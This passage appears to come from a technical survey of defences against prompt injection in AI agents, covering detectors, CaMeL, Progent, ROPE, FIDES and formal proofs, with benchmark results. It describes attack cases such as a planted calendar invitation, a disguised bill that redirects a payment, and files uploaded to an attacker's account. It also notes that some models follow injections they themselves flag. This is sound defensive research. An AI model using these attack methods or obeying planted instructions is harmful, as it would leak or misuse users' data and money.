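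A failure caused by a wrong input label is by definition a detector weakness, even though the mistake is in the harness and may take one line of code to correct. The detector still has the complete text, so an oracle in its place would return the correct verdict and prevent the failure. Sheltron, for example, raises far more false alarms when the harness labels a tool output "other", and a wrong label could cause another detector to miss injections. Rerunning the real detector with the right label would reveal the mistake before the operator spent money on a replacement.

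The same sentence can also be an attack in one task and a legitimate request in another. A user might ask an agent to carry out the action items in meeting notes, one of which is to forward the minutes to finance. In another task, the user asks only when the meeting starts, and an outsider has planted the instruction to forward the minutes. A detector that receives the notes without the user's request has to classify them the same way both times.

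Suppose 100 tool outputs contain identical notes, and the line is an attack in 30 of them. Passing them all causes 30 misses, and flagging them all causes 70 false positives. In general, if a share q of a text's appearances are attacks, a detector without the request makes errors on at least

min(q, 1 − q)

of them. An oracle makes none, because the tester knows which task each output belongs to. Its advantage over the real detector thus combines better judgement with extra information.

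Another stand-in for the detector can separate the two. It returns the best single verdict for each text, which in this example means passing all 100 outputs. Any harm that occurs with this stand-in but not with the oracle is due to the missing request. Improving a text-only detector cannot remove that harm, so it makes more sense to treat it as a design problem, even though a correct verdict would have prevented each attack. Supplying the request solves the problem only if the detector can use it. Sheltron, which was not documented for that purpose, became less accurate when given the request.

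### When a correct flag costs the user the task

When the harness drops a calendar listing because it contains a fake invitation, the attack fails, but so does the user's task. The detector's verdict was correct, so this failure is architectural. Testers will see it only if they measure task success during attacks, because the attack success rate is zero and harmless tasks are unaffected.

He and colleagues provide such measurements for five static attacks on AgentDojo. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B with PromptGuard and with no defence. Each attack covers 420 combinations of task and injection.

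| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, PromptGuard | User tasks completed, no defence | User tasks completed, PromptGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore previous | 25.24% | 0.00% | 45.95% | 19.52% |
| InjecAgent | 25.71% | 0.00% | 45.95% | 17.86% |
| Important messages | 27.38% | 20.00% | 50.48% | 37.62% |
| Tool knowledge | 41.90% | 31.19% | 48.10% | 36.43% |
| ChatInject | 46.19% | 0.24% | 31.90% | 16.19% |

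Against ChatInject, which imitates the markers that separate messages in a model's context, PromptGuard let one attack in 420 succeed, but the agent completed only about half as many of the users' tasks as it did with no defence. False alarms can't explain this drop, because the agent completed two more of the 97 harmless tasks with PromptGuard than without it.

The pattern across attacks suggests that PromptGuard's correct flags caused the drop in completed tasks. The number of completed tasks fell by about half or more where PromptGuard stopped nearly every attack, and by about a quarter where it stopped relatively few. He et al. explain that the detectors they compared discard the whole flagged output, including the data the agent needs. In such a system, a detector that catches more attacks can lower task success.

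PIGuard fits this explanation less well. It reduced the average ASR to 3.33%, compared with 10.29% for PromptGuard, yet the agent completed more tasks under attack with PIGuard (33.76%) than with PromptGuard (25.52%). Since both detectors discard flagged outputs, the ASR alone doesn't predict the loss in task completion. A record of what each detector discarded would help explain the difference.

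A tester could compare task success under two oracles, one that drops the whole attacked output and one that removes only the planted lines. The difference is the loss caused by discarding the rest of the output. The agent that He and colleagues retrained completed more than half of the tasks under ChatInject, so a large part of the data in the attacked outputs was still usable.

Attackers can exploit this response. To make the user miss the auditors' meeting, an attacker could send an invitation with an obvious injection, so that the detector flags the listing and the harness removes the real appointment. With an oracle, this would work every time. A tester who counts only stolen data and unauthorised actions would still record a perfect defence, because the attack involves neither.

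### Injections that a model flags and follows

A system can also fail to use a verdict that it could easily have obtained. Chen and colleagues used the same models as judges and, in separate calls, as agents. Of the injections that a model followed as an agent, 74.15% were on pages it had flagged as a judge. No detector screened the agents' pages in this experiment, so the agents acted without those verdicts.

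The combined figure covers very different models. Among Markdown pages where both calls gave a valid result, Claude Sonnet 5 recognised the injection but obeyed it in 19.74% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 1.97%. Llama 3.1 8B missed the injection and followed it in 18.95%. The models' accuracy and false-positive rates in that format imply that Sonnet 5 flags about 98% of attacked pages and Llama about 16%. When asked, Sonnet 5 can therefore recognise nearly every injection it follows, which suggests that the weakness lies in the system around the model. Llama misses most injections, so screening its own pages would prevent few of its failures.

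Connecting the two calls would make either model block about a fifth of the harmless pages it was meant to read, because Sonnet 5 also flagged 20.98% of clean Markdown pages and GPT-5.5 flagged 21.21%.

"Followed" is also a looser standard than a successful attack. It means that GPT-5.4 judged the agent's response or tool calls to have gone along with the injection. When Chen and colleagues ran original injections in a simulated environment and checked whether the attacker's goal had been met, attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded in only 2.05% of tasks. The two experiments differ in other ways, but many of the injections that were flagged and followed may have done no real damage.

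### Causes that researchers read from logs

Researchers more often diagnose failures by reading logs. In *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (November 2025), Ji, Wang and colleagues tested nine defences, most of them with GPT-4o as the agent's model. Two of the researchers independently read the logs of attacks that got through, then discussed their disagreements, and they identified six root causes of failure.

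| Root cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Imprecise control over the choice of tool | A defence that selects tools in advance picks the attacker's imitation of a market-data tool |
| Imprecise control over tool arguments | The plan includes a payment to refund a friend, and the agent pays the attacker instead |
| Incomplete isolation of planted text | An error message carries a planted instruction from a restaurant review to the model that writes the plan |
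| Errors by a checking model | AlignmentCheck approves opening an account when the user asked to compare investment portfolios |
| Gaps in security policies | A policy restricts which file the agent may read but not whom it may pay |
| Poor generalisation by a trained model | A model trained on injections in documents does poorly on injections in tool outputs |

Ji and colleagues describe the first four causes as architectural, including errors by a checking model. They argue that a language model's judgement is inherently unreliable, so a design that depends on it has a built-in flaw. Under verdict substitution, AlignmentCheck's error is a detector weakness, because it received the proposed action and approved it, when a correct verdict would have let the system block it. Ji and colleagues' classification suits someone choosing between types of defence. An operator who already has a detector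 and wants to know whether a better one would help needs the narrower definition of architectural weakness.

The restaurant review case is a clearer architectural failure. CaMeL is supposed to keep tool outputs away from the model that writes its plans. But when converting the review's text to a number failed, the planning model received an error message that contained the planted text. A detector that screened only the model's intended inputs would not have checked that message, however accurate it was.

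Ji and colleagues' figures for harmless tasks show how much the response to a flag matters. Task Shield checks whether each tool call serves the user's goals. When it flags a call, it gives the agent feedback instead of stopping it. It raised false alarms on about 46% of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks (an average of its false-positive rates, weighted by the number of tasks in each environment). The agent still completed 83.51% of the 97 tasks, compared with 80.41% with no defence. With BrowseSafe-Guard, by contrast, nearly every false alarm caused a task to fail. However, Task Shield used about 60 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

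False alarms can't fully explain IsolateGPT's drop in task completion. The system makes a plan from the user's request and checks later tool calls against that plan. By the same weighting, it raised false alarms on about 23% of harmless tasks, but task completion fell by 43 percentage points, to 37.11%. Even if every false alarm had made a task fail, about half of the drop would remain unexplained. Ji and colleagues attribute the large losses in systems of this type to designs that limit the agent's flexibility.

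They also wrote attacks for particular root causes, which supports writing a new attack for each configuration. One attack gave separate instructions to the checking model and the agent. It raised the ASR from 2.07% to 5.37% against Task Shield and from 0.95% to 4.53% against MELON. It would be useless against an oracle, which does not follow instructions, so replaying it there would not test the rest of the system.

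In another attack, a language model rewrote each injection to use tools that the user's task was likely to need. The reported attack success rate (ASR) rose from 0.84% to 3.37% against AlignmentCheck and from 0.48% to 1.91% against IsolateGPT. These increases are less certain because some of the rise may come from a change in scoring. A language model judged whether the rewritten attacks had succeeded, while the lower figures match those from AgentDojo's fixed checks.

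### Separating the model, the prompt and the architecture

Comparisons between complete systems can also mislead because a new system's lower ASR could come from a more capable base model, better prompts or a different agent architecture. *Agent-Fence* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, AAAI symposium, 2026) criticizes existing evaluations for mixing these factors together.

One study compared eight agent designs on the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the same 91 research questions. It tested 14 classes of attack and counted security breaks, such as an unauthorised tool call or a change to the agent's goal. The average break rate ranged from 0.29 for LangGraph to 0.51 for AutoGPT. The study also switched off individual components in two of the agents. Preventing the agent from saving to long-term memory reduced breaks from poisoned search material and manipulated plans by up to 35%.

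This is good evidence that the design matters when the model stays the same, but the exact rates need caution. The averages don't all cover the same attacks, because each includes only the attack classes that apply to that design. Puppala and colleagues also report conflicting results for direct prompt injection. They mark all eight designs as exposed to it, which by their rule requires a break rate of at least 0.30, but they report an average below 0.20. They did not vary a detector, so their study can't show how far more accurate verdicts would lower the break rates.

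The surrounding system also matters in tests of detectors, as results for PIGuard show. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, PIGuard nearly halved the number of harmless AgentDojo tasks that a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent completed, and Liu's replay also predicted heavy losses. But in He and colleagues' tests, a Qwen3-4B agent completed 63.92% of the tasks with PIGuard and 61.86% without it. The different models are unlikely to explain so large a gap, because losing a needed tool output should hurt any agent. The threshold, the format of the text sent to the detector or the handling of flags probably differed. Running both systems with PIGuard's recorded verdicts on identical outputs would show whether the gap comes from the verdicts or from how each system handles them.

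## Designs that limit the harm when a detector is wrong

A missed injection can only do what the agent's tools and permissions allow. If the agent in the calendar example can't email strangers, the fake invitation can't make it forward the password-reset email, whether or not a detector flags the listing. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares such limits to the defence against SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. Programmers prevent it by fixing the structure of each query before adding the user's text, rather than by getting better at recognising malicious queries.

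### Ways to restrict a misled agent

The simplest restriction is a set of rules about which tool calls are allowed, enforced by code outside the model. Progent checks the name and arguments of every tool call against such rules. For the calendar task, the rules might allow only calendar searches and emails to Priya. A language model writes Progent's rules from the user's request and can revise them during the task, so the rules can still be wrong.

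A system can also track where data came from. FIDES labels each piece of data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, applies those labels to anything the agent derives from it, and checks them before a consequential tool call. ROPE has a narrower rule. It blocks a call if a sensitive argument, such as an account number, comes from outside content rather than from the user. These systems depend on the initial labels being correct. If someone tricks the user into pasting an attacker's text into a request, the system will treat that text as the user's own. Narisetty and colleagues add that FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

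Another approach keeps text written by outsiders away from the model that plans. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) traces this approach to Simon Willison's Dual LLM pattern. In CaMeL, the best-known implementation, one model writes a program from the user's request alone, and a second, quarantined model reads the untrusted data but can't call tools. CaMeL also tracks where each value came from and checks that origin before every tool call.

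Finally, the system can ask the user to approve an exact action. In an example from *LEANGUARD*, a customer wants to exchange a product, and an attacker plants text to get the shop's agent to bill the price difference to the attacker's gift card. The system denies the call because the card isn't on the customer's account and the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange. A confirmation works once, for one action with particular arguments, and only if the records haven't changed since the customer saw them, so an attacker can't reuse it for a different payment.

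### The calendar request in CaMeL

Suppose the user asks a CaMeL agent to find out when Thursday's meeting with the auditors starts and email the time to Priya. The planning model, which has seen only this request, might write a program with three steps:

1. Search the calendar for Thursday.
2. Give the results to the quarantined model and ask when the auditors' meeting starts.
3. Email the answer to Priya's address in the user's contacts.

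The fake invitation arrives in step 1, and only the quarantined model reads it. That model may well obey the instruction to look for a password-reset email, but it has no tool for searching the mailbox. The program contains no mailbox search either, and nothing in the calendar can add one. The check before step 3 confirms that the address came from the user's contacts.

The attacker can still influence the answer. If the quarantined model may reply in free text, the invitation could make it return a message with a malicious link, which the program would send to Priya. If the program accepts only a time of day, the worst outcome is a wrong time. The check can't reject the answer for coming from the calendar, because the correct time comes from there too. Anthropic warns of a related mistake in systems where one agent reads outside content and passes its findings to another. If the second agent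 trusts those findings more than raw tool outputs, the attacker gains a new way in.

CaMeL's developers also demonstrated two side channels in the system, which leak information through the program's behaviour rather than its messages. In one, the attacker sets up an error that occurs only if private data meets a certain condition.

Some requests don't fit this design. If the user says "read this email and, if it's a meeting request, add it to my calendar", the outsider's text has to determine what the agent does. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem. The usual solution is to ask the user for confirmation, which again depends on people reading the prompts they approve.

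### Tests against attackers who adapt

Developers have mostly tested these designs on static attacks, which also made detectors look strong. Narisetty and colleagues compare CaMeL, FIDES and Progent using figures from the developers' own papers, but they ran an adaptive test only on Progent. Their agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on part of AgentDojo. The adaptive attack presented the malicious action as a routine, already authorised step to get the model writing Progent's rules to permit it.

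Averaged over three kinds of task, Progent reduced the static attack's success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded against it in 2.6% of cases. With Progent, the agent also completed fewer of the users' tasks under the static attack (27.1%, down from 45.2%) and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

This is weak evidence of robustness, as Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge. They wrote one attack template by hand and did not revise it when it failed. Its gentler wording may also have made the agent less likely to obey, so the low success rate could reflect a weak attack. In the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a defence. In one run, the agent read an injection in a calendar event, ignored it and summarised the day's appointments. Only the banking and team-chat tasks can therefore show whether the defence helps, and they had only 72 and 40 attack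 cases per run. In team chat, the drop from 10.8% to 4.2% is between two and three fewer successes per run.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test that includes CaMeL and Progent but not FIDES. A language model revises the injections for six rounds per target, and its only feedback is how often each earlier version succeeded. It isn't told which defence it faces, and each injection has to work on several user requests. The table gives the results for a GPT-4o-mini agent on 389 AgentDojo cases.

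| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard (a detector) | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard and CaMeL both stop every static attack, but only CaMeL also stops the adaptive ones. With four other models, adaptive attacks succeeded against CaMeL at most 1.8% of the time. DRIFT plans the agent's actions in advance, but it also uses a language model to judge whether instructions conflict with the user's task. Ma and colleagues attribute the rise in DRIFT's attack success rate to this use of a language model. Some adaptive attacks succeeded less often than the static ones because the test required newly written text. A real attacker could use whichever version worked better, so Progent's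 7.7% is probably lower than the success rate a real attacker would achieve.

With CaMeL, the agent here completed fewer than half as many harmless tasks as it did without a defence. CaMeL's developers reported a much smaller loss with OpenAI's stronger o3 model, from 84% of tasks to 77% under attack. A planner that has to write the whole program in advance may need a stronger model.

Limits on an agent's actions can prevent harm when a detector fails, as one successful attack on PIGuard illustrates. The user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The static injection is a message addressed to the AI assistant, and PIGuard removes nearly all of it. The revised injection looks like part of the bill, with a payee account, an amount due and a notice that the payment destination has changed. PIGuard passes it unchanged, and the agent pays the attacker. ROPE's rule would block this payment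 because the account number comes from the file. Applied strictly, it would also block payment of an honest bill if the user hadn't supplied the account number.

Such an injection is easier to write when the user's request leaves more to outside content. Against PIGuard, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user specified the whole action and in 54.2% of cases where the user told the agent to do whatever a document asked. With Progent, the rates were 3.1% and 8.3%. The second group has only 24 cases.

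Results from other settings are mixed. *AgentSys* (2026) uses isolated models to read untrusted data and return answers in a fixed format. The paper's own automated adaptive attack raised the ASR only from 0.78% to 2.06%, compared with 30.66% for a static attack on the undefended agent. But *INFUSE* (2026), which tests agents that issue shell commands, found no measurable security benefit from Progent or from a simplified version of CaMeL. The paper limits that conclusion to its own adaptations of the two defenses, and its version of CaMeL left out the quarantined model. A single shell command can do almost anything, so a useful rule for one is probably harder to write than a rule for a payment tool.

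### What strict limits cost

*LEANGUARD* tests a very strict policy on five small and mid-sized Qwen models in DTap, a collection of simulated business applications with built-in attacks. The policy permitted agents to read the customer's own records and public data but not to change anything. With the guard, the success rate of indirect attacks fell by about five-sixths, from 22.3% to 3.8%, but success on harmless tasks also fell by about three-quarters, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

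Most of this loss comes from the read-only policy, not from the checking itself. In the telecom application, where harmless tasks rarely involve changes, agents completed about 75% of them with or without the guard. For customer-service tasks without attacks, the developers wrote 45 rules that permit legitimate changes. Task success then fell only from 72.7% to 70.9%, which is not statistically significant. A policy that permitted normal changes on DTap would presumably let agents complete more harmless tasks there too, but it would also stop fewer attacks than the read-only policy.

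The developers proved mathematically that the guard never allows a call that its written policy forbids. The proof assumes that the guard receives accurate data about the application and that every consequential call passes through it. The proof can't show that the policy itself is right. A language model drafted the rules, and people then had to review them by hand.

The guard also can't stop harm in the text of an answer, because it only decides whether a tool call may run. Like other action screens, it would let a false meeting time planted in the calendar reach the user, since this requires no forbidden call. On DTap's customer-service and travel applications, attacks of this kind succeeded in 30.2% of cases with the guard and 41.0% without it. Some attacks on the medical application, such as manipulating a diagnosis, can also succeed through the answer alone. CaMeL's stated goals likewise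 exclude preventing harmful text.

Open-ended tasks are harder still for strict designs. In *AgentDyn* (2026), agents handle shopping, software projects and everyday errands, and each task includes legitimate instructions that the agent finds only while working. CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of four models, because its program is fixed before those instructions appear. Its ASR was also zero, but that is of little use if the agent never finishes a task. With Progent, agents completed between 3% and 25% of the tasks, compared with 10% to 60% without a defence. Using a detector instead didn't solve the problem, as agents completed 3% to 12% of the tasks with PIGuard and less than 2% with ProtectAI's detector.

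ROPE did better when Ma and colleagues ran it on the same benchmark. GPT-4o-mini completed 43.3% of harmless tasks with ROPE and 46.7% without it, and adaptive attacks succeeded only 2.9% of the time. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, completion fell more, from 36.7% to 25.0%. This suggests that checking the origin of a few sensitive arguments may reduce task completion less than planning everything in advance. Some of these researchers also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be valuable.

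These designs also vary widely in how many tokens they use. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer through its screen. It reports an overhead of 1.88 times the undefended agent's tokens for the CaMeL version and 29.6 times for the FIDES version, which resends the full history to the planner at every step.

### Removing a tool before the first untrusted read

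An operator can also give an agent a powerful tool at the start and remove it when the agent reads outside material. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves that the timing of the removal matters, for example when an agent with a messaging tool has to read both an untrusted email and a secret.

| Order of steps | What an injected message can leak |
|---|---|
| Read email, read secret, remove tool | The secret, before the tool is gone |
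| Read email, remove tool, read secret | Private data already in the agent's memory |
| Remove tool, read email, read secret | Nothing |

Dongol defines security by comparison with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys injected instructions. The real agent is secure if injections let an attacker learn nothing that they couldn't also learn from the reference agent. Dongol proves that the agent is secure under every plan if the system permanently removes all the tools an injection could call, no later than the agent's first read of untrusted data. Dongol checked the proof with Isabelle/HOL, a program for verifying mathematical proofs.

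The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- A trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, trusted code carries it out, and every tool call passes through a trusted monitor.
- Each injection triggers a single tool call.
- The points at which the model obeys do not depend on secrets or on the monitor's responses.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the messages that reach them, but not their timing or which calls the monitor refused.
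- No tool gives the attacker a chance to choose its reply after seeing the agent's query, as a search engine run by the attacker would.

The first assumption doesn't hold for an ordinary agent, whose model chooses each call after reading the last result. The theorem also doesn't require the agent to be useful, so a monitor that refuses every call would satisfy it. In the calendar task, removing the email tool before the agent reads the calendar would prevent the leak, but the agent could no longer write to Priya.

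User approval can restore that ability, but if the user approves only "the next email", the injection can use up that approval to send private data, and the monitor will then refuse the real message. If the user instead approves the exact recipient and text, the injection can send only an identical email. Dongol proves that approving the exact email is secure against an attacker who sees only the messages. An attacker who can also time them may learn whether a piece of private data matches the approved text, because the injected copy arrives slightly earlier than planned.

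The first theorem covers only leaks. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) extends it to other unwanted actions, such as payments and deletions. An agent asked to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email would violate the new property if planted text made it send a second payment or delete the email. It would not violate the property by obeying an instruction to change the payee to Mallory, because the reference agent would also pay Mallory if the invoice's payee field named her. The rewritten bill that fooled PIGuard exploits the same weakness, and stopping it requires a separate rule about which payees are acceptable.

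### Whether security should depend on a detector

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published an argument against depending on detectors, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C, an NCSC technical director, writes that a language model only predicts the next token and has no built-in boundary between data and instructions. SQL injection can be fully prevented because databases do have such a boundary. He therefore expects that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and advises developers to limit its impact with safeguards that don't use a language model.

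He recommends that a model reading someone's text have no more privileges than that person. Since any stranger can send a calendar invitation, an agent reading one shouldn't be able to search the user's mailbox. He is wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection. He is also wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because attackers can reword an attack endlessly. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

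Ma and colleagues make a similar argument based on their experiments. A developer can retrain a detector on the injections that got past it, but the attacker can then run the same search against each new version.

Willison (2026) also concluded that an agent at risk of attack is safe only inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted network access and no passwords or keys to steal. Willison was agreeing with Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who had reported an attack on Claude Code's auto mode that he claims works 80% of the time. In a few cases, auto mode's classifier allowed a malicious program to start and then blocked the agent's attempt to stop it. Willison later accepted a reader's point that the attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, since the agent never followed planted instructions. The case is still evidence that a classifier can misjudge actions, but not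 that it misses injections.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* recommends restricting the agent's environment first and influencing the model's behaviour second. The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands but misses about 17% of overeager actions, so Anthropic describes it as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one. In an internal exercise, a colleague tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that stole login credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Blocking network traffic to unknown addresses would have stopped the theft.

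Strict limits don't always make an agent less useful. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84% because the agent could work inside it without asking.

Limits on what an agent can do can also fail. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs in a virtual machine, which at the time could send data only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own servers. A malicious file contained instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent uploaded the user's files to that account, and the network filter let them through because Anthropic's address was on its list. Anthropic now blocks requests that carry any key other than the one it issued to that virtual machine.

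This is one reason Anthropic still scans what tools return. Another is that an injection may leave no trace, since the log shows only a successful, authorised call. Anthropic accepts the added delay and the missed attacks because an attack may be noticeable only when the text arrives.

Microsoft's products give detectors a larger role. Copilot Studio, for example, lets a tool call proceed by default when its detector is slow. That default favours usefulness and is reasonable only if other controls limit what the call can do.

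The two positions overlap, since the NCSC accepts techniques that make attacks harder and Anthropic puts containment first. They differ most over tasks where tight limits would make the agent useless. AgentDyn's results suggest that many such tasks exist and that current detectors often handle them badly too.

### What a detector adds once permissions are tight

With tight permissions, a detector is useful mainly against attacks that rely on actions the agent is still allowed to take. These include false statements in an answer, a changed payee on a bill the user asked the agent to pay, and uploads to an approved address. A flag can also warn the operator that someone is attempting an attack. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal it early, and flagged tool outputs could do the same.

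A detector's overall detection rate can greatly overstate how much protection it adds to an agent whose permissions already block most attacks. Suppose an agent would carry out 1,000 attacks if it had no protection, and its permissions stop 900 of them. The remaining 100 are disproportionately attacks that look like ordinary data, which are the hardest for detectors to catch. If a detector catches 780 of the 900 but only 20 of the 100, its overall rate is 80%, but it prevents just 20 more attacks, not the 80 that this rate would suggest.

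Restricting an agent's permissions does not reduce the number of harmless tasks that a detector's false alarms interrupt. An operator should test the detector with those permissions in place, using attacks that they allow, and compare the extra attacks it stops with the harmless tasks it blocks. If the detector adds little protection, logging its flags without blocking anything would keep the early warning and avoid the interruptions.
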